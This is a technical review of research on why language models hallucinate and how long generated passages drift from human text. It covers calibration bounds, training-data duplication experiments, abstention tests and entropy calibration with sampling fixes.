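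Ramesh and colleagues also added random noise to the count of every possible pair of entries, including pairs absent from the training data. Hallucination rose as the noise increased. Noise and duplication both distort a model's frequencies, but duplication moves probability towards known facts, while noise can move it towards unseen combinations. Making a model less calibrated therefore doesn't by itself make it more truthful.

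### From film records to language models

The first version tested large language models through in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Miao and Kearns reported that hallucination still rose with the singleton rate. This is weak evidence about training, because a large model also has knowledge from pretraining, and the singleton rate of the prompt is a poor measure of how often those facts appeared in the pretraining data.

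In the latest version, Miao and Kearns tested training directly. They created 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They used four sentence templates to vary the wording and Pareto counts to produce singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5, an encoder–decoder model that processes the whole input before writing, and GPT-2, a decoder-only model that processes text from left to right. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to less hallucination, and also to faster learning of the facts.

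Miao and Kearns describe in detail one run with the smaller T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28%. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate in free writing fell by about 40%. They also tested recall with prompts such as the start of a sentence giving someone's birthday. Errors on these prompts dipped slightly and then levelled off, whereas they kept falling under ordinary training.

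Timing mattered, and it mattered differently for the two kinds of model:

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (small and large) | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 (medium and large) | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

Most current assistants are decoder-only, like GPT-2, but the 40% figure comes from a less similar kind of model. In GPT-2, the same late repetition made matters worse. All four models also date from 2019 or 2020 and have fewer than a billion parameters. The paper's introduction reports a significant fall in hallucination in six of eight configurations, but the significance tests in its results section compare miscalibration, not hallucination, before and after repetition.

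Neural networks also differ from bigram models when training repeats the whole dataset. Repetition leaves every probability in a bigram model unchanged, because the model records only relative frequencies, but it can push a neural network from learning general patterns towards memorising examples. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b for one pass over materials data, its calibration error stayed nearly flat as the singleton rate rose. After three or five passes over the same data, the error grew with the singleton rate.

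### Is removing duplicates a mistake?

Developers usually remove duplicates from training text to prevent overfitting and help models generalise. The first version argued that they may be removing too many, and that they could reintroduce some during post-training. The experiments support reintroducing some duplicates better than they support leaving web text as it is. Miao and Kearns repeated records they knew to be true, whereas a web corpus also contains repeated errors, which duplication would reinforce. They did not compare a model trained on a deduplicated web corpus with one trained on the original.

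Repeating even true facts can make a model generate them too often, as in the two-film example. Miao and Kearns compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They therefore advise developers to check which examples they repeat. Repetition also takes computing power. In their fine-tuning tests, reducing hallucination by up to 38% required 1.5 times the baseline computation, and reducing it by up to 62% required 2.5 times.

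Memorisation may also interfere with learning rules. Repeating the statement that 17 + 38 = 55 could teach a model that sum without teaching it to add, and Miao and Kearns leave open whether duplication harms such skills. The materials experiment gives some reason for concern. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models trained on more singletons identified more new materials after one pass through the data, but that this advantage disappeared after three or five passes. Extra passes improved results when singletons were rare and worsened them when singletons were common. The experiment repeated all the data, so selective duplication might do less damage.

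Privacy presents another conflict, because a model that memorises its training text may reveal personal information. Differentially private training reduces this risk by limiting each example's influence and adding noise. Ramesh and colleagues taught invented facts to a pretrained GPT-2. Without this protection, the model learned even facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. At the two strongest privacy settings, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. A developer who wants strong privacy may therefore be unable to repeat a fact often enough for the model to learn it.

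Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random and suspect that targeting singletons would work better, since random selection wastes repetitions on facts the model has already learned well. Targeting singletons might backfire in a pretrained model. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan found that fine-tuning on lesser-known facts made models less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when all the facts had appeared in pretraining. Their analysis shows how such training can make a model ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the correct one.

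## Whether giving up calibration removes false facts

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on false statements shrinks as miscalibration grows, so it doesn't rule out a badly calibrated model that is perfectly truthful. Later theoretical work shows that a model must give up calibration to avoid false facts, but that giving it up doesn't help if the model still makes claims it has no grounds for.

### Generating answers and checking them

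Kalai and colleagues connected a model's ability to make true statements with its ability to recognise them. They extended the original theorem to include questions and counted "I don't know" as a valid answer.

In the recognition task, a classifier sees a question with a response and has to label the response valid or invalid. Half of the test cases come from the same error-free source as the training data, and the other half are wrong responses picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used as the classifier. A program computes the model's probability for the response and labels the response valid if that probability is above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of wrong responses. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

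The result is a lower bound on the share of the model's responses that are wrong:

error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − calibration term.

The calibration term is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of responses above the threshold and the share of the source that does. The fraction in the middle uses the counts for a single question. For birthdays it is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid.

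The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a wrong date. Each wrong date has a weight of ½ × 1/364 in the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/364. Accepted wrong dates therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classification error.

The second kind of mistake is to reject a valid response. The rejected valid responses' share of the source is twice their test weight. Apart from the calibration term, the model puts the same share of its output below the threshold. Little of that output can be valid, because each question has at most two valid responses and the model gives any that fall below the threshold a probability of at most 1/364 each. The rest must be wrong, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

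Suppose the training data contain the right date for 80% of birthday questions, weighted by how often each question comes up, and no clue about the other 20%. Suppose the source always gives a date. Three models have memorised the 80%, but each treats the remaining questions differently.

| Response to the unseen 20% | Calibration term | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date each time | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
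| One arbitrary date per person, the same each time | 19.9% | none | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | none | 0% |

The classification error is 10% for all three models. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the work, explains why. The training data contain no information about the unseen birthdays, so the correct dates could just as well be drawn after training has finished. Any model's classifier is therefore no better than a coin flip on those questions, and getting half of that 20% wrong gives an error of 10%.

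The second and third models are almost equally miscalibrated, and the bound guarantees nothing for either of them. Yet the second makes as many errors as the calibrated model, and the third makes none.

In practice nobody knows the unseen share, so the paper estimates it with the singleton rate, which here is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. With N examples and 99% confidence, this estimate subtracts another (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the guaranteed minimum error rate, much more than in the original theorem. With a million examples the subtraction is 11.8 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 8%. With 100 million examples the minimum rises to about 18%.

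Adding honest "I don't know" responses to the training text doesn't remove the problem. The supplement describes a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen person, it abstains exactly as often as the source does and otherwise picks a random date. If the source abstains on a question 30% of the time, the learner guesses the other 70%. Its abstention rate reflects how often the writers didn't know the answer, which may have little to do with whether the learner has seen it.

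Some errors remain however calibration changes. When each question has exactly one valid response and abstaining isn't allowed, the calibration term drops out of the bound. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. The correct ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for "He lost it and was completely out of" it is "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives each ending the same probability after either prompt. If the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, whatever those probabilities are. Fixing this requires a model that uses more of the sentence.

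### The slope of the log loss

Kalai and colleagues give an exact form of their argument that pretraining should leave only a small calibration term. They multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. If those responses make up a share q of the model's output and a share p of the source, the loss (with natural logarithms) changes by

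ln(sq + 1 − q) − p ln s.

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is q − p, and its absolute value is the calibration term. A sufficiently flexible model at a minimum of the loss must therefore have a calibration term of zero.

In the earlier example of 50% of the output against 60% of the source, the slope is −0.10 and the best value of s is 1.5. Closing this gap of ten percentage points saves only about 0.03 bits per response, so the argument holds only if training comes very close to a minimum.

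It also requires the model to generalise. The loss in the formula is the loss on fresh text from the source, but training lowers the loss on a finite sample. A model that has memorised its sample can be at a flat point of the training loss while giving no probability to any other text. Kalai and colleagues suggest estimating the calibration term by comparing training samples with generated ones, but this check would miss such a model, as would Miao and Kearns's estimate. Comparing generated samples with held-out text would detect it.

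### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

The 2025 preprint reproduced two plots from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI grouped the options A to D by the probability the model gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. Before post-training, the probabilities roughly matched the share of correct options across the groups. Afterwards they matched much less well, and OpenAI wrote that post-training had hurt calibration significantly.

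These plots are now historical, and they were always indirect evidence, because they compare confidence with correctness on exam questions, not the frequency of facts in free text with their frequency in a source. The general bound is also weak for multiple-choice questions. With three wrong letters for each right one, its middle term alone lowers the bound by 33 percentage points.

Newer tests on open models gave similar results. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, counting differently worded answers as the same if they had the same meaning. The base version and a version fine-tuned on worked examples were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference alignment, was significantly miscalibrated. The researchers attribute the difference to the training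 objective, since only the first two versions learned entirely from a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Size mattered little for base models, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

Post-training also made GPT-4 more truthful in one respect. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods, but reinforcement learning from human feedback brought large gains. These gains should not be attributed to the loss of calibration, because the theorem concerns rare facts, whereas popular falsehoods are common in training text and a model can learn them from repetition.

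Kalai and colleagues conclude that only base models have to hallucinate. Their example of a model that doesn't is a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound implies that a system with no errors must have a large calibration term wherever the source contains many facts that the system couldn't have learned. This system does, because it abstains far more often than people do in writing.

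The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), leaves out the plots and the lookup table. It keeps the theorem and slope argument, and cites other studies for the calibration of pretrained models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. Miscalibration is necessary for a model to be truthful about facts it couldn't learn, but it isn't sufficient, because the model that gives one fixed wrong date per person is miscalibrated and no more truthful.

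### Innovation

Das and Srivastava attribute a calibrated model's false statements to innovation, the probability the model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that produces such statements in 10% of its outputs has an innovation rate of 10%. Unlike miscalibration, the innovation rate depends only on the model and the training data, so a developer can estimate it by generating samples and checking whether they appear in the training data.

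In Kalai and Vempala's framework, the training data are all true, so any false statement a model generates is new. Conversely, under the original theorem's assumptions about unseen statements, a model that generates anything new will almost certainly generate something false.

Calibration matters here only as one cause of innovation. A calibrated model gives each statement the average true probability of its group, which is above zero if the group contains a true statement. So if a true statement is missing from the training data, the model must still sometimes produce it, which makes the model innovative.

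The new bound on the error rate doesn't mention calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)),

where K is the largest number of facts the world can contain and |U| is the number of unseen statements. With a million falsehoods per fact and δ = 0.01, the bracket is at least 0.9999. If 10% of a model's output is new, at least 9.999% of its output is false. A developer could distort the model's probabilities in any way, but only a distortion that reduced the share of new statements would lower this figure.

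Das and Srivastava's bound also weakens less than the original when the data give clues about which unseen statements are true, because the imbalance between facts and falsehoods scales their bound instead of being subtracted from it. If a clue can make an unseen statement up to 1,000 times as likely to be true as the average one, the original theorem no longer guarantees anything at a singleton rate of 20%. In Das and Srivastava's version, the bracketed term falls to 0.9, so at least 90% of the new output is still false.

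A second bound holds with even greater confidence. Its proof considers the new statement that the model produces most often. If that statement's probability is small, the model has spread its new output over many statements, and the few unseen facts can account for only part of it. If the probability is large, the statement is almost certainly false, because the model had no basis for choosing it. In both cases the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. For a world with a million facts (K = 1,000,000) and an innovation rate of 10%, the bound is about one output in ten million. This rules out a hallucination rate of exactly zero, but it is far below the rates people care about.

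Das and Srivastava introduce the same division by K + 1 when they translate their results back into missing mass. They accept this in order to remove the original theorem's dependence on the number of training documents without assuming regular probabilities. With a million facts, the division shrinks a missing mass of 20% to 0.00002%, and the miscalibration must still be subtracted, so the useful result is the one stated in terms of innovation.

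Das and Srivastava's experiments are small. They repeated Miao and Kearns's test with 10,000 invented biographies and found that every new record was false, as expected when the entries have no pattern. A second test used 2,350 customer reviews of up to 20 words each. They trained models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, and counted an output as a hallucination if it couldn't pass for a review. They labelled about 900 outputs themselves and also had four language models judge outputs. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

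This second test relaxes the assumption that only sentences in the source are valid, since a new sentence could be a good review. But it measures whether older word-by-word models produce sensible text, not whether they state facts. Current assistants constantly write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, and most of these are not false. Many reword known facts or follow from rules. Das and Srivastava address part of this by adding a stricter count, in which a sentence is new only if a text-similarity model finds nothing close to it in the training set. They leave open whether the link holds for modern language models.

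They also suggest that feedback may let a model keep saying new things while making fewer mistakes, if people or programs can check its outputs for truth and developers retrain it on the results. Retrieval, where a system looks up documents before answering, has a more limited effect in their framework. It adds the retrievable documents to the statements the system has seen, but the system can still produce statements outside that set.

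### Covering every valid output

A separate line of theory, which doesn't use frequencies, also concludes that a generator can't have every desirable property at once. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began it in 2024 with *Language Generation in the Limit*. In their setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. The generator is given a list of candidate languages, which can be infinite, and an adversary shows it strings from one of them, one at a time. After some finite time, the generator must produce only valid strings it hasn't seen.

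Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every such list. The result was surprising because work going back to the 1960s had shown that identifying the true language is impossible for most lists. But their method covers the whole language early on, when it still makes mistakes, and later avoids mistakes by leaving out valid strings. They left open whether another method could avoid mistakes while still covering the whole language.

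Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class can be consistent and also have breadth. The class includes generators that predict one token at a time. Like Kalai and Vempala, they drew the training strings at random. They call a generator consistent if the chance that it can produce anything invalid or already seen falls to zero as the training set grows. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one. They call a lack of breadth "mode collapse", a term from research on image generators that repeatedly produce a few kinds of picture.

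A toy example shows the source of the conflict. Suppose the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. A generator that draws from every unseen number except the smallest will eventually stop producing invalid numbers. If 5 is the invalid number, then once 1 to 4 have appeared, 5 is always the smallest unseen number, so the generator never draws it. If every number is valid, the generator makes no mistakes, but at each moment it leaves out one valid number.

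No method can do better in the adversary's game. The adversary can hold back 5 while showing other numbers. If the generator never drops 5, then 5 may be the invalid number, in which case the generator is wrong forever. If it does drop 5, the adversary reveals 5 and holds back the next unseen number. If this continues forever, all numbers are valid, and the generator has excluded a valid number infinitely many times.

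A generator that gives up breadth here leaves out very little, since only one number is missing at any time. So the impossibility result alone doesn't show that a truthful generator must be narrow in the everyday sense. Under its strict definitions, a generator is inconsistent if it gives a single invalid string a probability of even one in a trillion, and it lacks breadth if it gives a single valid string a probability of zero. Kalai and Vempala's theorem, by contrast, concerns how often a model is wrong after a given amount of training.

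The two settings also differ in what a learner can infer. In the original theorem unseen facts are arbitrary, but strings in a candidate language can follow a pattern, which gives the generator clues about those it hasn't seen. The settings are connected because perfect calibration implies breadth, since a calibrated model gives every true statement some probability. Breadth is much weaker than calibration, because a model could get every frequency wrong and still cover all valid outputs. In most of these problems, such a model still couldn't avoid invalid outputs.

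Kalavasis and colleagues prove that negative examples, which are training strings labelled as invalid, make it possible for a generator to have both consistency and breadth for any list of candidate languages. In the toy example, a generator can include every number until it sees one labelled as invalid. The researchers take this as a sign that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucination without narrowing the output too much. However, their theorem describes what happens with unlimited data. Such feedback also helps less with arbitrary facts, because learning that one date is not somebody's birthday leaves 364 others.

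### What repetition and abstention cost

Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model can be sure of avoiding false statements only by repeating its training data or declining to answer. Pure repetition fails at the main task of pretraining. If the missing mass is 20%, one new document in five states a fact to which the model gives zero probability, which makes its log loss infinite. Pure repetition also rules out new systematic facts, even though the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get these wrong. The model can't add two numbers unless that sum was in its training text, and it can't summarise a document it hasn't seen.

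Abstention is less drastic because a model can limit it to questions it is unsure about, but it has to judge which those are. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table gives the shares of correct and wrong answers, with the wrong shares calculated from the published scores.

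| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model lost some correct answers in avoiding wrong ones, and the ratio varied a good deal. GPT-5 lost 7 points of correct answers and avoided 30 points of wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 and avoided 19. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user and on whether the test gives any credit for abstaining.

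Between 9% and 20% of the answers were still wrong after the check. Comparing two answers catches errors when a model gives a different guess each time. In May 2025, for example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The check can't catch a wrong date that a model gives every time.

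## Why long generated passages drift away from human text

A language model that predicts each next token well can still write long passages that become less like human text as they go on. The theorem about false facts doesn't capture this drift because it treats a document as a single output. Researchers can't measure it by counting outputs either, since a model almost never writes the same long passage twice. Instead, they compare the model's average log loss on human text with its average entropy on text it has generated.

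### Entropy calibration

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a model entropy calibrated if its log loss on human text equals the entropy of its generated text. The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the model's token probabilities over human passages, and the entropy is the same average over passages sampled from the model. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate both, whereas the grouping definition of calibration may be impossible to measure on free-running text.

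A generator that satisfies the grouping definition is also entropy calibrated. Outputs in the same group have the same model probability, and each group's total probability matches its real frequency, so the average log probability is the same for real and generated outputs. The example spinner generator's log loss and entropy are both 1.97 bits. At temperature 0.5, its log loss rises to 2.00 bits and its entropy falls to 1.89.

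A model can be entropy calibrated and still get many individual frequencies wrong, because entropy calibration only requires two averages to agree. For example, a generator that picks every token uniformly at random is entropy calibrated but writes gibberish. Entropy calibration is therefore informative only when log loss is also low.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the failures with samples from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, continuing Wikipedia articles. The low-entropy samples, at 0.1 to 1.2 bits per token, include a long numbered list of storms and an almost word-for-word article about an episode of *The Office*. The high-entropy samples, at 7 to 11 bits, include an incoherent passage about alchemy and clay and a string of broken web code. Those in between, at about 3.7 bits, read like ordinary articles but aren't reliable. In one, a game show starts on August 13 and something else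 happens "the following evening on August 19".

### Perplexity on real and generated text

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this comparison and found that the entropy of generated text rises well above the log loss. The paper reported both as perplexity, which can be read as the effective number of choices for the next word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy or loss in bits, so a model choosing among eight equally likely words has a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8.

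| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity on its own long passages | Increase in bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.68 |
| LSTM with character-based inputs | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 (a transformer) | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 1.37 |

An LSTM is an older neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. Transformers, which can use all the earlier text directly, have largely replaced it. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on real text and the largest increase. The models used different text and vocabularies, though, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

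Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy by giving each model real text to start from, having it generate more than 500 passages, and recording its uncertainty at the 700th word. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-2's training or validation data, so they used *New York Times* articles as the real text for that model. GPT-2's loss on these articles was close to the loss OpenAI had reported.

Cao and colleagues found that log loss on long human passages, by contrast, stays flat or falls slightly with position. This agrees with research going back to 2002, which found that the entropy per word of human writing stays roughly constant through a document. A well-calibrated model should therefore be about as uncertain at its thousandth token as at its hundredth.

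### How small errors accumulate

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from human-written text, so a poor prediction doesn't affect the next one. When the model generates text, each token it draws becomes part of the input for the next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting problem, known as exposure bias. After one error, every later token depends on a passage that contains it, which moves the model's probabilities away from those it would give after correct text.

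Braverman and colleagues give an extreme example in which this damage barely affects the log loss. Suppose a model writes perfectly but has a 1 in 1,000 chance, at each word, of switching permanently to random words. About 10% of its passages will have switched by word 100, and 63% by word 1,000. But the possibility of switching lowers the probability the model assigns to a 1,000-word human passage by a factor of at most about 2.7. That adds less than 1.5 bits to the loss on the whole passage, or about 0.0014 bits per word, so the model would look nearly perfect in an ordinary evaluation.

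They also prove a limit on how far the two averages can differ. Let ε be the model's average excess log loss per word, compared with a perfect predictor and measured with natural logarithms. For passages of T words from a vocabulary of M words,

|log loss − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

The result applies to a model mixed with a small amount of uniform noise, so that no passage has zero probability. For long passages, the second bracket is close to ln M, and the limit grows with the square root of the length.

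The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between two distributions to the square root of half their Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over T words, the divergence adds up to about Tε, so the distance between the model's passages and human passages can grow as √(Tε). Multiplying by the largest possible loss per word gives the bound.

The bound is loose. If ε is 0.001, the square root reaches 1 at about 500 words. The limit is then at least ln M, the entropy of completely random words, so it rules nothing out. The bound also applies in both directions, so entropy could rise or fall. It shows that a low log loss can't guarantee stable long passages, but how much real models drift has to be measured.

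### Rare tokens and more data

Cao and colleagues asked whether larger language models trained on more data would drift less. They first studied a simple model of the problem, based on the idea that text goes wrong when a language model produces something that appeared too rarely in its training data for it to learn how to continue.

The simple model counts how often each token appears among m training tokens and generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to those counts. If it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with C more bits of entropy. If the chance of drawing such a token is q at each step, the chance of having derailed after t steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ, or about qt while qt is small. The expected excess entropy at step t is then about qtC, which grows linearly with length at a rate that depends on q.

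The chance q is the singleton rate, which also estimates the missing mass in the theorem about false facts. How quickly q falls with more data depends on how much of the text is made up of rare tokens. In a power law, the token ranked i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A low α means a heavy tail, where rare tokens together make up much of the text.

A token with probability p appears exactly once among m training tokens with probability mp(1 − p)^(m−1), which is close to mp × e^(−mp). This is tiny if mp is very small, because the token probably won't appear at all, and tiny if mp is large, because it will probably appear many times. Most singletons therefore have a probability near 1/m. Under the power law, tokens with that probability have a rank proportional to m^(1/α), and the number of tokens around that rank is proportional to m^(1/α) too. Dividing the number of singletons by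 m gives

q ∝ m^(1/α − 1).

This holds when the training set is large, the vocabulary is unlimited and α is above 1. In simulations with a limited vocabulary, Cao and colleagues found roughly the same slope until the number of training tokens reached about a third of the vocabulary size.

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a thousandfold increase in data cuts the chance of derailing tenfold. If α is 1.1, the exponent is −1/11, so the same increase cuts the chance only by about half, and a tenfold cut requires 10¹¹ times as much data. More data turns old singletons into familiar tokens, but when the tail is heavy, it adds new singletons almost as fast.

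### Tests on models of different sizes

Cao and colleagues then measured the drift in 19 base models from four open-weight families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The human text came from Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming contest problems, with 5,000 examples of each. The stories and solutions also came with the original prompt or problem.

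Entropy rose with length in every family. It rose at similar rates in small and large models for articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

To compare these results with the simple model, the researchers estimated α from the frequencies of the 5,000 most common tokens in each dataset. They then fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and log loss as model size increased. The table gives the exponents, where 0 means size makes no difference and a more negative number means faster improvement.

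| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction for Wikipedia can't be taken literally, because it implies that singletons become a larger share of the data as the training set grows, whereas their expected share can only fall. The formula doesn't apply when α is below 1, so it makes sense to read the exponent as close to zero.

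The newer models improved more than the older ones. With an exponent of −0.13, the gap would shrink by almost half from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, which is 144 times as large. At that rate, shrinking the gap tenfold would take a model about 50 million times as large. For code, an exponent of −0.35 would shrink the gap by more than 80% over the same range. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but three of the four families have no public record of their training data.

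The results support the predicted order, with code improving faster than prose. They are weaker evidence for the formula, since three kinds of text provide only three points and two of the predictions are near zero. The formula also concerns the amount of data, while the experiment varied the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but the five Pythia models all trained on the same text. The experiment did not test whether passages go wrong just after a rare token or idea, so code might drift less for other reasons, such as its strict grammar.

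### Lower temperature and truncation

Operators usually prevent the drift by making improbable tokens even less likely. Lowering the temperature does this gradually. Truncation removes some tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, such as the top 50. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 90%, so it keeps many tokens when the model is uncertain and few when it is confident. Min-p sampling removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

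These methods steady the text because most of the tokens that could derail it are improbable, but people also use improbable words. Suppose a model's next-token probabilities are exactly right and truncation removes the least likely tokens, which together hold 2% of the probability at each step. A human passage of 1,000 tokens would avoid all the removed tokens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The truncated model therefore assigns zero probability to nearly every real passage of that length, and its log loss is infinite.

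Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, because a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write. They tested temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and found that each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss. For a given kind of text, entropy and log loss were equal at a similar temperature in small and large models. This may explain why operators still use about the same temperatures for both, even though large models predict text better.

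At the right temperature, a model can be entropy calibrated and still have the wrong frequencies. Lowering the temperature offsets occasional derailments by making rare words less likely everywhere, including in passages that were going well. This loss of variety matters when a developer wants many different attempts at a hard problem or uses a model to write training data.

### Instruction tuning

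Assistants write long, coherent answers even though the base models behind them drift. Cao and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models and offer an explanation. In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, much as lowering the temperature does.

In Qwen2.5, the effect was stronger in larger models, and the largest ended up with entropy below its log loss. Instruction tuning concentrates probability on the kinds of responses developers want, and nothing in the process stops this when entropy falls to the log loss on human text. A model that started with too much entropy can therefore end up with too little. Its text is then more predictable to the model than human writing is, and in extreme cases becomes repetitive.

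The Llama 3 models were an exception, becoming more miscalibrated after instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues suspect that their software split text into tokens incorrectly for these models, so this result is hard to interpret. The comparison also measures assistants against a target they weren't trained to match. An assistant that has learned to answer questions clearly should give a lower probability to an amateur story from a web forum.

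### Rescaling whole passages

Braverman and colleagues proved that a model can become entropy calibrated without increasing its log loss. Their first method raises the probability of each whole passage to a power b, then divides by the total, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A power above 1 favours passages that were already probable. This works well against derailment because a passage with hundreds of random words already has an extremely low probability, and the power makes it even lower.

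The method chooses the b that gives the lowest log loss on human text. If p is the original probability of a passage, the new log loss for whole passages is

−b × (average of ln p over human passages) + ln Z.

Where the log loss is lowest, its slope with respect to b is zero. This slope is the average of ln p over the adjusted model's passages minus the average of ln p over human passages, so the two averages are equal at that point. That makes the adjusted model's entropy equal to its log loss. The adjusted model's log loss can't be higher than the original's, because the options for b include b = 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

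Z is hard to calculate because it requires a sum over every possible passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ passages of 1,000 tokens.

Lowering the temperature gives different results from rescaling the probabilities of whole passages. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature sampling makes the probabilities add up to 1 at every token, while whole-passage rescaling does so only once. Suppose a model starts a two-word text with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Only one word can follow A, while four equally likely words can follow B. The table shows the chance of each first word when b is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

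| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 31% | 69% |
| Whole-passage rescaling | 0.4² = 0.16 | 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 | 64% | 36% |

Temperature favours B, the more common first word, while rescaling favours A because the single text that starts with A is more probable than any of the four that start with B.

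Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximated whole-passage rescaling by repeated rewriting. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the model write a new ending from there, and keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the more probable one. The program doesn't have to compute Z, because the rule uses only the ratio between the two versions' probabilities. With b = 4, this method raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems from 50% to 75%, compared with 69% for low-temperature sampling. It generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

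This makes approximate rescaling usable for some tasks, but it doesn't show that the method calibrates text. Karan and Du chose b for accuracy on reasoning problems and didn't fit it to the log loss on human writing.

### Adjusting for future entropy

The other repair adjusts probabilities one token at a time. It predicts how uncertain the model would be after each candidate token and makes those that lead to unpredictable continuations less likely. In the two-word example, A leaves no uncertainty and B leaves four equally likely choices, so the adjustment divides B's squared weight of 0.36 by 4. This gives 0.09, the same weight as whole-passage rescaling.

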